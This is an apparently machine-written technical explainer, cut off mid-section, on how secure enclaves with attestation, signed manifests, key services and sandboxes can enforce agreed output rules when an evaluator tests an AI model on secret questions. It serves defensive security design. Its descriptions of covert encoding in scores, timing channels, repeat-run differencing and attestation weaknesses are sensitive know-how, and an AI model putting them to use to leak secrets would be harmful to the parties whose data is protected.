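# Enforcing agreed output rules in a secure enclave with attested and formally verified release code

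## What an agreed output rule is and who might try to break it

A secure enclave is a part of a computer, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. The processor encrypts that memory with a key that stays in the hardware, so an administrator who inspects it from outside finds only scrambled data. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who want to run private work on someone else's machine. Two organisations that distrust each other can also share an enclave. Each sends in something secret, a program inside computes on both secrets, and only an agreed result comes out.

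The textbook case is the Millionaires' Problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without telling each other their bank balances. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enclave solves it. One millionaire starts an enclave with a short open-source program. Both check that it is the program they expect, then upload their balances. The program outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Evaluating AI models poses the same kind of problem, but with larger secrets and far more code. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a pilot of such an evaluation with a Google model.

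### Why each side holds back

An evaluator owns a benchmark, a set of test questions that is useful only if the model wasn't trained on them. If the questions leak into training data, the score overstates the model's ability. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Leakage can be unintentional. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's ordinary interface puts them on the company's servers in plain text, where they are protected only by a contract and a promise not to keep logs.

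The model owner's secrets are the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and the inference code that runs them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

Both worries are more serious between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers treaties that would require a state to test a powerful model before deploying it at scale, for instance for how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. A rival state would want to check the result. The paper notes that past verification schemes depended politically on avoiding leaks that would create serious security risks, and that model weights, algorithms and training data are all highly sensitive. The state doing the checking also has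 secrets to protect, since a good set of questions about weapons reveals what the people who wrote it know.

An enclave alone is not enough, because it keeps out the machine's owner but does not restrict the code inside. Trask and colleagues warn that code an outsider cannot inspect might copy out all of that outsider's data. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) write in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that ordinary confidential virtual machines rest on the assumption that everything running inside them is mutually trusted, which rivals cannot assume. No one can recall weights or questions once they leave the enclave, so each side needs to know what can leave before it sends anything in.

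### What the parties agree on and how they check it

The parties agree beforehand on a release rule, which sets what may leave the enclave, in what form and to whom. The release filter is the code inside the enclave that applies the rule, and all output must pass through it.

Because neither party can look into the machine to check that the agreed filter is there, both rely on a measurement. This is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the code and settings loaded into the enclave. Changing even one byte changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to write a different program with the same hash.

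The enclave's hardware then produces an attestation, which is a signed report containing the measurement. Trust in the signing key rests on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. A remote party can therefore check the signature, compare the measurement with the value it expects, and only then send its secret, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, describes the process more generally in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* as one machine producing believable information about itself and a remote party deciding whether to trust it. That decision is separate from checking that the attestation is genuine, because a program that leaks everything can still have a genuine attestation.

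Attestation relies on the trusted computing base, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For an enclave, it runs from the chip through the operating system up to the filter, and a flaw in any layer can undo the guarantee. The lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, are closed source, so every party has to trust the chip maker. Two companies may accept that easily, but two states may not, since one of them may be home to the chip maker. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into chips.

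### The example: 500 secret questions

Suppose a model owner and an evaluator agree to test one model on 500 secret questions. One run produces one record, which both of them receive. The release rule allows that record and nothing else to leave, and the record has five fields:

- a fixed version number for the format
- the hash of the model
- the hash of the benchmark
- the score, a whole number from 0 to 500
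- a pass flag, computed from the score by comparing it with a threshold that the parties set beforehand

The questions, the model's answers, the weights, the logs and any error messages stay inside.

Three pieces of code handle the secrets while producing that record. The inference code runs the weights to answer each question. The evaluation code supplies the questions, marks the answers and adds up the score. The filter takes the score, checks that it is a whole number in the permitted range, works out the flag, and writes the record with the version number and the two hashes.

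The hashes tie the score to one model and one benchmark, so nobody can later attach it to a different model or claim it for a harder test. They can't be used to recover the model or the questions. Once the model and benchmark are loaded, the hashes are fixed. The version number never changes, and the score determines the flag. Only the score can vary independently, so there are 501 possible records.

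Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *Attestable Audits*. They ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a small Llama model inside an enclave. In their design, the audit code outputs a single aggregated result, and the enclave publishes an attestation that binds the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset.

The enclave deliberately releases the score, which depends on both parties' secrets. Computer scientists call this kind of release declassification. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give as everyday examples releasing the average salary from a confidential payroll and rejecting a login, which reveals to an intruder that the guess was wrong. They see the difficulty as determining whether an attacker can use the permitted release to extract more than anyone intended. They describe a policy that lets a system reveal at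 most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. If the policy doesn't specify who picks the digits, an attacker can request different ones each time until they have the whole number.

The 500-question test has the same weakness if the release rule doesn't cover repeat runs. An evaluator can blank out one question, run the test again, and compare the two scores to learn whether the model answered that question correctly, provided the model gives the same answers to the other questions both times.

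Two further terms describe ways of cheating. Covert encoding means hiding a message in the choice among outputs that the release rule permits. For example, evaluation code could ignore the answers and report 237 because 237 stands for some fact about the weights, and the rule would still permit the record. A covert channel is any route out other than the content of the agreed output. The same code might finish early to signal a 0 and late to signal a 1, and an accomplice with a clock could read the bit without opening the record. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, already distinguished a message encoded in a program's bill from one encoded in its effect on the system's load. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary entry *covert channel*, covers unintended or unauthorised channels within a system that let two cooperating entities pass information against its security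 policy, and could be read as including both kinds of cheating. The two are worth separating because checking the record's contents does not stop code from signalling through its finishing time.

### Who might cheat, and for what

The AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic write in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that each party to a confidential computation should treat the others as threat actors. In the 500-question test, four people or organisations are therefore possible threats. Some want to steal a secret, and some would be satisfied with falsifying the score.

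The owner of the machine could want either secret or both. The owner may be a cloud company with no stake in the result, a company working for one of the parties, or one of the parties itself. It controls everything outside the enclave. Thijsman and colleagues assume an owner who can start the enclave with altered software, replay or hold back network messages, and pause the enclave at will. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and that chip vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they claim to resist. ANSSI advises users with such an adversary to find a provider they trust or to use hardware under their own physical control. Rivals will struggle to follow that advice, because each has reason to fear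 a machine that the other controls.

The model owner normally writes the inference code and has a motive to steal the evaluator's questions, because it could train its next model on them. The code must read each question unencrypted to answer it, so it holds the evaluator's entire secret while the test runs. A model owner also wants a good score, and might submit a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The hash in the record reveals the substitution only if somebody compares it with the hash of the model that customers use. Schnabl and colleagues do this by having the enclave that serves customers check the model's hash against the published audit.

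The author of the evaluation code, normally the evaluator, might try to extract the weights, or failing that, anything about the model that the score leaves out, such as its architecture or which questions it got wrong. A number between 0 and 500 is far too small to hold a whole set of weights, but it could encode a single fact. That might be enough for a rival state that wants to know whether the model can carry out one step in making a weapon, since a yes or no takes only one bit. The author could also write code that falsely fails a competitor's model that deserved to pass.

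The two authors would catch some of this by reading each other's code, but their code contains trade secrets and they would rather not show it.

The author of the filter could leak a secret without help, because the filter is the last code to touch the record and one extra line could copy part of the secret into it. Publishing the source does not remove this danger, since the program that runs is a compiled file and may not match the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model owner builds the enclave program, the other parties cannot be sure that the owner has not added a way to reveal their data, and the same is true if the machine's owner builds it. Hiring a neutral contractor does not solve the problem, because either side could bribe the contractor.

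One party can hold more than one of these roles. For example, an evaluator who writes the evaluation code and also rents the machine can plant a delay in the code and time it from outside. Thijsman and colleagues allow for parties that collude, but they exclude denial of service because a machine owner who shuts down the enclave stops the test without breaking the secrecy they set out to protect.

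### Four views of what to rely on

There are four views of what the parties should trust when they let a result out:

- Review the release code and check its hash: both parties read the code that decides the output, and then confirm from the attestation that this code is what the enclave loaded.
- Restrict the exits of untrusted code: the evaluation code can stay unread, because the system around it gives it no way out except the channels that the parties have declared.
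- Permit only a rigid format: whatever the code inside does, the filter passes nothing but a small record in which each value has exactly one valid string of bytes.
- Prove what is disclosed: a mathematical proof about the release code shows that its output depends on the secrets only in the way the parties agreed.

A design can combine several of these four views. The design of Schnabl and colleagues combines three in some form: an open-source base image that anyone can inspect and rebuild, a sandbox around the audit code and the model, and a single aggregated result as the audit's output. Some of the views also depend on others. Thijsman and colleagues use a trusted agent inside the enclave to restrict how data can leave untrusted code, and that agent must be open source or auditable by all the parties. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an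 earlier and much smaller pilot in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute approved and signed all the code before it ran, along with policies on its inputs, outputs and execution. This was feasible because the pilot used only GPT-2 and five rows of data.

Four questions test these views, separately and in combination. Does a matching hash show that the agreed code is running? Does a proof about the filter hold for the running enclave, with its compiler, operating system and chip? Can a permitted field carry a hidden message past a correct filter? Can secrets leak through timing, failures, or the signature on the record? The third question is the hardest, because inspecting a number such as 237 does not reveal whether it is a genuine result or carries a hidden message.

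## First view: review the release code and check its hash

If the release filter is short, engineers for the evaluator and the model owner can each read it line by line and confirm that it writes only the five agreed fields. The enclave's hardware then shows both sides that this program is the one that loaded, so neither has to trust the other's claims about the filter. Both still have to trust the chip maker, but they accepted that when they agreed to use an enclave.

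The argument is strongest when there is little code to review. In *Federated Analytics in Practice*, Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024) describe a system at Meta that gathers statistics from people's phones, which they tried on nearly 100 million Android devices. They deliberately kept the enclave's job small. It adds up the phones' numbers, drops groups with too few people in them, and adds random noise. Everything complicated happens on the phone beforehand or on ordinary servers afterwards, so an auditor of the enclave can ignore it. The filter in the 500-question test does even less than this enclave.

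Checking by hash also takes little computing time. Thijsman and colleagues found that an AMD processor takes about 4.4 milliseconds to produce a signed report. Running inside the encrypted virtual machine slowed a matrix multiplication by less than 1%, and a small model that recognises handwritten digits by about 20%. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, took roughly 100,000 times as long as their enclave design on the same kind of multiplication.

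The weak point of this approach is the engineers' reading of the code. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". People who hold this view can accept that, because they rely on the engineers to judge what the code does and use the hash only to check that the machine is running a build of the source code the engineers reviewed.

### From starting the enclave to sending the secrets

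Most of the designs below use SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for encrypting whole virtual machines. AMD designed it to protect against a hostile hypervisor, the machine owner's software for starting and running virtual machines.

The process begins with measured boot. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's starting memory in small blocks called pages. A separate small processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, updates a running hash for each page:

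`new hash = SHA-384(old hash, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)`

The final value is the measurement. Each value feeds into the next, so even loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses changes the measurement.

According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in a typical direct start-up covers the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, the initial file system in memory, and the processor's starting state. It leaves out disks the machine opens later and programs it downloads. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, reports that the measurement typically includes only the hash of the virtual firmware. In that case, a match proves nothing about the filter. To cover the filter, the parties can put it in the starting memory, or have each measured stage hash the next one before running it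 and keep the hashes as further evidence.

Once the enclave is running, its code generates a key pair. Anyone may have the public key, and the private key stays in encrypted memory. Each party then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.

The code now requests a report from the Secure Processor. The request includes a 64-byte field, which the code fills with hashes of the nonce and the public key and the Secure Processor copies into the report next to the measurement. The request travels through an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor can't replace the hashes. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key derived from the chip's built-in secrets and its firmware versions, and an intermediate certificate links that key to AMD's root certificate. The report is trustworthy only if the key is still secret, and researchers have extracted enough information from AMD's first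 SEV-SNP chips to forge reports.

Each party follows the signature back to AMD's root and compares the measurement with the value it expects. It also checks the hashes of the nonce and the key, confirms that debugging is off, and rejects firmware versions with known flaws. Each party should calculate the expected measurement on its own computer. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) publishes the recipe for its enclave image so that anyone can rebuild it and calculate the measurement. This works only if the build produces the same bytes every time.

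A party waits until all these checks pass before it encrypts its secret with the enclave's public key and sends it. The phones in Meta's system do the same, and stop if any check fails.

Without the enclave's public key in the report, a hypervisor could pass on a genuine report with its own public key and decrypt any data sent in reply. Without the nonce, it could replay an old report. This would usually gain it nothing, because the old private key disappeared with the old enclave, unless someone had extracted that key.

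### Where the release rule sits

The filter's code may stay the same for years, while the threshold, the model and the list of recipients change with every test. The parties can fix those details in four places.

| Where the rule sits | Who sets it | Who could change it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the measured image | Whoever builds the image | The builder, before launch, and every change gives a new measurement |
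| As a hash in a field fixed at launch | Whoever starts the enclave | The same person, up to the moment of launch, and nobody afterwards |
| In a manifest signed by a key that the report names | A participant, once the enclave is running | A participant, until the enclave locks the manifest, and afterwards only if the measured code allows it |
| In a policy that a key service checks | Whoever writes the policy | The author, until someone encrypts data under it, and afterwards only if the key service's code allows it |

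Putting the rule in the image is simplest. The pass threshold is then a number in the source code, so changing it from 400 to 380 changes the measurement. But a new measurement doesn't show what changed, so even after a harmless edit, both parties have to review the source again, rebuild the image and agree on the new measurement.

A field set at launch allows the image to stay the same from test to test. AMD's report has such a field, 32 bytes of "host data" that the hypervisor fills in when it starts the virtual machine and that nobody can change later. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the hash of an "execution policy". Parma is part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where it runs customers' programs in packages called containers. Even if the virtual machine is genuine, the host still chooses which containers to start inside it. A malicious host could start the expected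 ones, wait until the customer has released its keys, and then start another that leaks the data, and a report made earlier would not show the extra container.

Parma's policy therefore lists every action the host may request. It gives the hash of each disk the virtual machine may open, and the exact commands and settings for each container. A program in the measured image, the guest agent, hashes the policy it receives and compares the result with the launch field. From then on it rejects any request the policy doesn't allow. Johnson and colleagues say this proves by induction that every later state is safe, because the starting state is safe and every permitted action keeps it safe. The proof depends on what the policy permits, and they leave the user to decide whether the image and the policy are acceptable. Enforcing the policy added less than 1% to running time.

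The host can fill in the field even though it is the suspected attacker, because the customer has already hashed the policy on its own machine. If the host enters a different hash, the customer sees the mismatch and sends nothing. The hardware keeps the value from changing after that check, but it doesn't enforce the policy. The guest agent does that, so the parties have to read the agent's code as well.

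### The Two-Way Confidential VM's signed manifest

Thijsman and colleagues fix the rule after the virtual machine has started. Their manifest, σ, is a document that lists the participants, their code and data, the permitted connections between them, and who receives which output. A program inside, the attestation agent, makes a key pair, with public key pk_G and private key sk_G. If μ is the measurement, n is a participant's nonce and H is a hash function, the agent asks the hardware platform P for the report

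`ρ = Attest_P(μ, H(pk_G), n)`

and sends each participant

`(ρ, pk_G, Sig_sk_G(σ))`

where the last item is the agent's signature on the manifest. The hardware signs a statement about the key, and the key signs the manifest. A participant checks that the report is genuine, that μ is the expected measurement, that n is its own nonce, and that pk_G matches the hash in the report. It then verifies the signature on σ and compares σ with the manifest it negotiated. In the prototype, the 64 free bytes of AMD's report hold SHA-256 of the nonce followed by SHA-256 of the public key. The two hashes fill the space exactly.

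Before any of this, one participant has to lock the manifest by sending it to the agent's `/lock` address. If the agent finds no existing lock in its memory, it stores the manifest and handles all later requests according to it. If it finds one, it refuses the new manifest with HTTP error 400 (bad request). Only a full reset clears the lock. Participants submit their code and data only after the lock, and the agent checks each submission against the manifest before a sandbox runs the code.

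The paper calls the manifest immutable, which is true only as long as the agent works correctly. The processor finishes its measurement, μ, before the manifest arrives, so μ is the same whichever manifest the agent holds. The hardware's report doesn't record whether a lock exists. A check in the agent's Python code stops a second manifest from replacing the first, and the hardware shows only that the agent containing this check was loaded. If a bug let two simultaneous requests both find the memory empty, the second manifest could overwrite the first without changing the measurement or the key. The paper's security evaluation incorrectly states that running under a different policy would produce a different μ. Participants detect a different manifest by reading it.

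Putting the manifest's hash directly into the report, which Asad and colleagues describe as a common pattern, wouldn't remove the dependence. The enclave's own code sets those 64 bytes for each report, so it would still determine which manifest the report identifies.

The prototype falls short of the design in three ways. It doesn't verify who is making a request, so a stranger could lock a manifest first. The honest participants would notice and withhold their secrets, so the stranger could stop the test but not steal anything. The prototype also doesn't encrypt its connections, which a real system would need to do before anyone uploaded a model. More seriously, it collects evidence only from the processor. Thijsman and colleagues concede that this doesn't correctly attest the top layers of software on operating systems that record those layers in a virtual security chip. Those layers include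 the agent, which the manifest's immutability depends on.

In return, the same image can be used for any number of tests, and each participant gets the whole rule in readable form. For the 500-question test, where the parties know the rule before they start, using the launch field gives a firmer result for about the same work.

### Google's access policies and key service

Phones upload data when they are charging and on WiFi, and the enclave that will process the data may not start until days later. A phone can't check an enclave that isn't running yet. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's solution, a long-running service between the phone and the enclave that holds the decryption keys.

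The key service runs in enclaves. A phone checks the service's attestation, takes a public key from it, encrypts the data, and attaches an access policy that lists every computation that may ever use the data. When an enclave later requests the data, the key service compares that enclave's attestation with the policy and releases the decryption key only if they match.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Google uses to study how people use its AI tools. The policy lists the hashes of the programs that may process the data and limits how many times they may use each upload. It also sets ε and δ, two numbers that limit how much the results can reveal about any single upload under differential privacy, a method that keeps this amount very small by adding noise to the results.

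A query or a language model may process each upload separately before the totals are computed. The policy deliberately doesn't specify what that processing does, because the noise limits what anyone can learn from a single upload regardless. The policy does need to specify the evaluation code for the 500-question test, because the test's score has no noise and code that nobody else has read could put a message in it.

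*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models under a policy that contains the entire Python program. The policy also lists the hashes of the software that runs the program, from the firmware and kernel up to the container, and this software won't run any other Python program. The program controls what leaves the enclave unencrypted, so outsiders have to read it to find out whether it adds enough noise. In the published example, the program stops with an error if the privacy loss goes above 0.58 on the scale that Google uses. The operator can still supply settings while the program runs. Google doesn't have to publish these, so auditors can see how the program uses them but not what they are. Google has trained models this way for Gboard, its Android keyboard, including a Japanese one that used 17.8 million uploads.

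A policy's author can write a new one at any time, but it applies only to later uploads, because data already sent stays tied to the policy that the phone attached. Authors can keep some flexibility by listing several versions of a program in a policy, which lets the operator run any of them. Phones upload data only if the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public log. The log lets outsiders find a bad policy, though it doesn't prevent one, and it stops Google from showing different policies to different phones.

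This protection again depends on measured code. If a bug in the key service released keys to the wrong enclave, the policy would protect nothing. The service also keeps a record that persists between runs. Eichner and colleagues warn that an operator could run an analysis with one person's data, run it again without, and subtract the results. An evaluator could do the same by blanking out one of the 500 questions and repeating the test. An ordinary enclave can't count its own runs because it loses its state when it restarts. Google's key service stores its record of past use in the same memory as the decryption keys, so wiping the record also destroys the keys.

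Two rivals could each keep their own secret encrypted and run a key service on their own premises, so they wouldn't need a shared one. Each service would release its key only to an enclave with the right report. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar key release for Azure customers. Each rival could loosen only the policy protecting its own secret, and could refuse to release its key a second time.

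### Binding a score to the run that produced it

All four ways let the parties check the rule before anything runs. But a regulator who sees the score a month later needs evidence of which model and benchmark produced it. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed Attestable Audits to provide that evidence.

After checking a first attestation, the model provider uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted audit code and dataset. The enclave runs the audit in a sandbox and collects one result, R. It then hashes the model, computes a joint hash of the audit code and dataset, and requests a second attestation. The result and this attestation go into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.

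According to the paper, the second attestation binds the hashes to the result R, but the last attestation call in the pseudocode passes only the hash of the model and the joint hash. If the system were built exactly as printed, the enclave would publish signed evidence that this model went through this audit, but the score would be unsigned. The machine's owner could then change the score before it reached the log. This looks like a slip, because the paper elsewhere defines such an attestation as covering a hash of the output. Adding the hash of R to the call fixes it.

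If the auditor fixes a bug in the code but keeps the same questions, the joint hash changes, and an outsider can't tell that the questions stayed the same. The record in the 500-question test avoids this problem by including a separate hash of the benchmark.

The design also relaxes the requirement that both sides read the code. The auditor shows the audit code and dataset to the regulator but not to the model provider, who has to rely on the regulator's review and on the sandbox.

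The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so Amazon both owned the machine and signed the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so readers can choose whose signature to trust. But each extra machine holds the same secrets, and a breach of any one enclave could leak them. Memory limits forced the researchers to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while a less compressed copy on a graphics processor scored 58.9%. Compression also changes the model's hash, so they add an earlier step in which an enclave compresses the model and attests to both hashes.

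### The 500-question test with a launch field

Suppose the model owner and the evaluator choose the launch field. They write a rule document that lists the five fields of the record, the score range of 0 to 500, a pass threshold of 400, and the two recipients. It also contains the hashes of the model, the benchmark, the inference code and the evaluation code. Each party hashes its own files and gives the hashes to the other.

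Both parties read the source of the enclave image, which contains the filter and a small loader that receives the uploads. Each party builds the image on its own computer, calculates the expected measurement and hashes the rule document. The machine's owner then starts the enclave and enters the rule document's hash in the launch field. The loader hashes its own copy of the document and stops if the result differs from the hash in the field.

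Before sending anything, each party asks for a report with a fresh nonce and makes four comparisons:

- the measurement in the report with the one it calculated
- the launch field with its own hash of the rule document
- the first 32 free bytes with the hash of its nonce
- the other 32 free bytes with the hash of the public key it received

If all four match and the signature and settings are correct, the model owner uploads the model and the inference code, and the evaluator uploads the benchmark and the evaluation code. The loader hashes the four files and compares them with the four hashes in the rule document. This check would also catch a benchmark with a blanked-out question, because its hash would be different. The evaluator could run the altered benchmark only under a new rule document, which the model owner would have to accept.

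After the run, the filter writes the record and the enclave requests one more report. This time the 64 free bytes hold the hash of the record and, again, the hash of the public key. The report leaves the enclave together with the record, so the rule has to permit both. Each party then makes six comparisons:

- the measurement with the expected one
- the launch field with the hash of the rule document
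- the hash of the public key with that of the key it used for its upload
- the hash of the record it received with the one in the report
- the model hash in the record with the one in the rule document
- the benchmark hash in the record with the one in the rule document

If the machine's owner changed a score of 237 to 437 on the way out, the hash of the record would no longer match. If the owner passed on a record from some other run, the hash of the public key would be wrong.

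Both parties have read the loader, the filter and the rest of the image. The inference code and the evaluation code also handle the secrets, but each party knows the other's code only by its hash. The hash of the evaluation code proves to the model owner that the evaluator didn't swap the code after they agreed. But the hash will still match if the code was already written to report 237 as a signal when they agreed.

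## Second view: leave the evaluation code untrusted and restrict its exits

The model owner and the evaluator have both read the filter, but neither has read the other's code, because both programs contain trade secrets. They might not learn much from reading it anyway. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern software is difficult to audit fully because it combines low-level system code with many libraries that change independently. AI agents make auditing harder still, because they write and run new code during a job, after the enclave has produced its attestation.

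On the second view, secrecy should depend on which exits exist rather than on what the code does. A program can leak a secret only through an exit, and an enclave has far fewer exits than lines of code. If both parties know every exit and who is on the other side of it, the evaluator's code can stay secret and could even be malicious. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem in 1973. Enclaves make it harder because the operating system normally confines programs, and the attacker may control the operating system of the machine running the enclave.

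### Confining a program that has already read the secret

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) presents a sandbox for services such as tax preparation and genetic screening, where the customer's data is secret and the company won't show its program. Ryoan runs on SGX, Intel's technology for putting part of a single program in an enclave. The enclave holds the trusted sandbox, which loads the company's program, called a module in the paper.

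The sandbox builds on Native Client, a Google tool for running untrusted machine code. Before a module runs, a validator disassembles it and rejects it unless its instructions follow a strict format that keeps it inside its own memory. The module can't create new code while it runs. Its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, go to the sandbox.

Passing those requests on could leak secrets even if they contained no secret data, because a module could encode what it had read in their number and size, which the operating system could observe. So once a module receives secret input, it can no longer communicate with the operating system. The sandbox provides substitutes inside the enclave: files that it loaded beforehand, temporary files, and a fixed pool of memory. Everything the module needs has to fit in memory, because fetching data from disk would again create requests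 that the operating system could observe.

Encryption doesn't hide the length of the result when it leaves the enclave, so a module could return 1,000 bytes to signal a 0 and 2,000 bytes to signal a 1. Ryoan therefore sets the output's length with a formula that depends only on the input's length. The customer approves the formula beforehand as part of the plan, and the sandbox pads or cuts every output to fit.

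A module could also leak data through its finishing time. Hunt and colleagues say that a fixed processing time would prevent this, and that a module limited to eight possible finishing times could leak at most three bits. They implemented neither defence, and they excluded execution time from the attacks that Ryoan has to stop. Their prototype does limit a module to one such signal per request. After each request, the sandbox destroys the module or restores a clean copy of it, so it can't carry one customer's data into another's request. Restoring a copy avoids reloading the module's data, which can be slow. Their virus scanner takes 24 seconds to load its database but only about an eighth of a second to scan an email.

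Confinement slowed image recognition by 27%, email filtering by 48% and translation by 91%. A health analysis took 419% longer because its classifier does so little work that the fixed overhead of buffering and padding accounts for most of the running time. These figures combine measurements on real hardware with simulated delays, since Ryoan needs SGX features that Intel had not yet released.

Ryoan fixes the length of an output but doesn't check its contents. This is safe for the customer's secrets, even if a module hides them in the output, because the result goes only to the customer. Each piece of data carries tags that name the owners of the secrets in it, and a module's output carries the tags of everything the module has read. The sandbox removes the customer's tag only when it sends the result to that customer.

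The 500-question test is different because its score depends on both parties' secrets and both parties receive it. Under Ryoan's rules, only a party's own module could remove that party's tag, so neither party could receive the score until the other party's module had removed its tag. Hunt and colleagues include such a module in their health example, in which the genetic testing company 23andMe sends data to a classifier run by Amazon. A second 23andMe module checks that the classifier's result doesn't reveal 23andMe's methods, then removes 23andMe's tag. This module is a release filter, and under Ryoan, 23andMe decides what it checks.

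### Declaring every exit in advance

The Two-Way Confidential VM of Thijsman and colleagues lets any number of parties bring code and data into one enclave. It confines their code with WebAssembly, an instruction format that browser makers developed to run code from websites safely. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to files, the network or a clock. It can call only the outside functions that it lists as imports and that the surrounding software supplies.

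The manifest, which the agent has already locked, also lists the imports that each component may have. The agent enforces it in four steps:

1. It puts each uploaded component in quarantine and compares the component's imports with the manifest. If they don't match, it discards the component without running it.
2. It joins the accepted components into one program, with only the connections that the manifest specifies.
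3. It runs that program. Each component has its own memory, so one component can pass data to another only through a declared function.
4. When a party asks for its result, the agent looks up that party in the manifest and returns only the outputs assigned to it.

The prototype doesn't verify who is making a request, so anyone who supplied the evaluator's identifier at the last step could collect the evaluator's result.

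In the 500-question test, only the filter should be able to write an output file. The current WebAssembly tools let only one component in a combined program use a given system interface, such as file access. Giving file access to the filter would stop the other components from writing files, but the inference code and the evaluation code also need to read the weights and the questions. The filter would have to load these and pass them on, so it would do more and take longer to review. Thijsman and colleagues mention a tool, wasi-virt, that gives each component its own restricted version of the interface.

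The overhead depends mainly on how a program uses memory. For a matrix multiplication, which reads memory in order, the sandbox and the encrypted virtual machine together added 6.18%, of which 5.36 percentage points came from the sandbox. A database with five million rows in memory ran at about half its normal speed for insertions and lookups, and at about two thirds for reading the whole table. Nearly all of that slowdown came from WebAssembly. Programs that access scattered locations in a large amount of memory slow down most. In a test that did only this, each access took around 13 times as long once the data no longer fitted in the processor's cache.

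Surprisingly, the sandbox didn't slow down the small model that recognises handwritten digits. Inside the encrypted virtual machine, the WebAssembly version took 2.75 seconds and the ordinary version took 2.89. But an ordinary version compiled with looser rounding rules, which WebAssembly doesn't allow, took only 1.49 seconds. None of the benchmarks used a graphics processor, which a large language model would normally need, so the slowdown from sandboxing a frontier model remains unknown.

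### Moving the restriction outside the enclave

Ryoan and the Two-Way Confidential VM both put the sandbox inside the enclave, so every party has to accept the same sandbox and adapt its code to it. MICA, by Al Sadi and colleagues, moves the restriction into the firmware that manages the enclaves. Each component gets its own enclave, where it can run unmodified, with its own operating system if needed. They built MICA on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which let them add the restriction without changing the hardware.

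An ordinary enclave can share memory with the host at any time, and its attestation doesn't record this. Under MICA, each enclave uploads a policy that lists every region of memory it will share, the parties it will share it with, and whether each party may read or write there. The policy also covers events that hand control to the host, such as page faults, since code could use them to signal. The firmware can allow each type of event, remove the information it carries, or block it, which is the default. When the policy arrives, the firmware cuts off any memory shared with the host that the policy doesn't list, and nobody can change the policy after that.

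A policy can also impose conditions on the enclaves at the other end of a channel. For example, the model owner could require that any enclave receiving the model's answers has no channel to the host, because that enclave could otherwise pass the answers on. The firmware follows the channels from one enclave to the next and checks that the policies at both ends are compatible. If a new enclave's policy conflicts with the others, the firmware shuts that enclave down.

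MICA can then produce one attestation for the whole group. It contains each enclave's measurement and policy, and shows which channels are active. Attesting each enclave separately would prove what code each one had loaded, but not how they were connected.

For the 500-question test, the parties could use three enclaves, one each for the inference code, the evaluation code and the filter. Only the filter's enclave would be a gateway, MICA's term for an enclave that may communicate with the host. It would receive the encrypted uploads and pass them to the other enclaves, and later send out the record. Each party would have to wait for the group attestation before sending anything secret, because MICA does not restrict an enclave until that enclave has uploaded its policy.

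The costs fall almost entirely on the setup:

| Cost of MICA | Measured value |
|---|---|
| Code added to the trusted firmware | 3,723 lines, or 7% |
| Extra time to start an enclave | 2–4% |
| Uploading and checking a policy | about 1.5 seconds |
| Attesting a group of two enclaves | 246 milliseconds |
| Attesting a group of three enclaves | 598 milliseconds |

Attestation time rises steeply because the prototype searches its table of shared memory inefficiently, which Al Sadi and colleagues plan to fix. Once a channel is open, enclaves exchange data directly through protected memory. These messages arrived 2.5 to 14.5 times faster than encrypted messages sent through the host's memory. Chips that support Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture are not yet widely available, so the researchers took these measurements on a small development board running OpenCCA, which approximates real hardware's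 performance.

Al Sadi and colleagues describe MICA as separating confidentiality from trust in the code, which is true of the enclaves behind the gateway. In their video example, a compromised encoder can read the unencrypted video but can send it only to the next stage, which checks it for nudity. The gateway still has to be trustworthy because it handles the unencrypted data and can communicate with the host, so the parties still have to review code, though much less of it. MICA's threat model excludes timing channels.

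### Checking code that its owner keeps hidden

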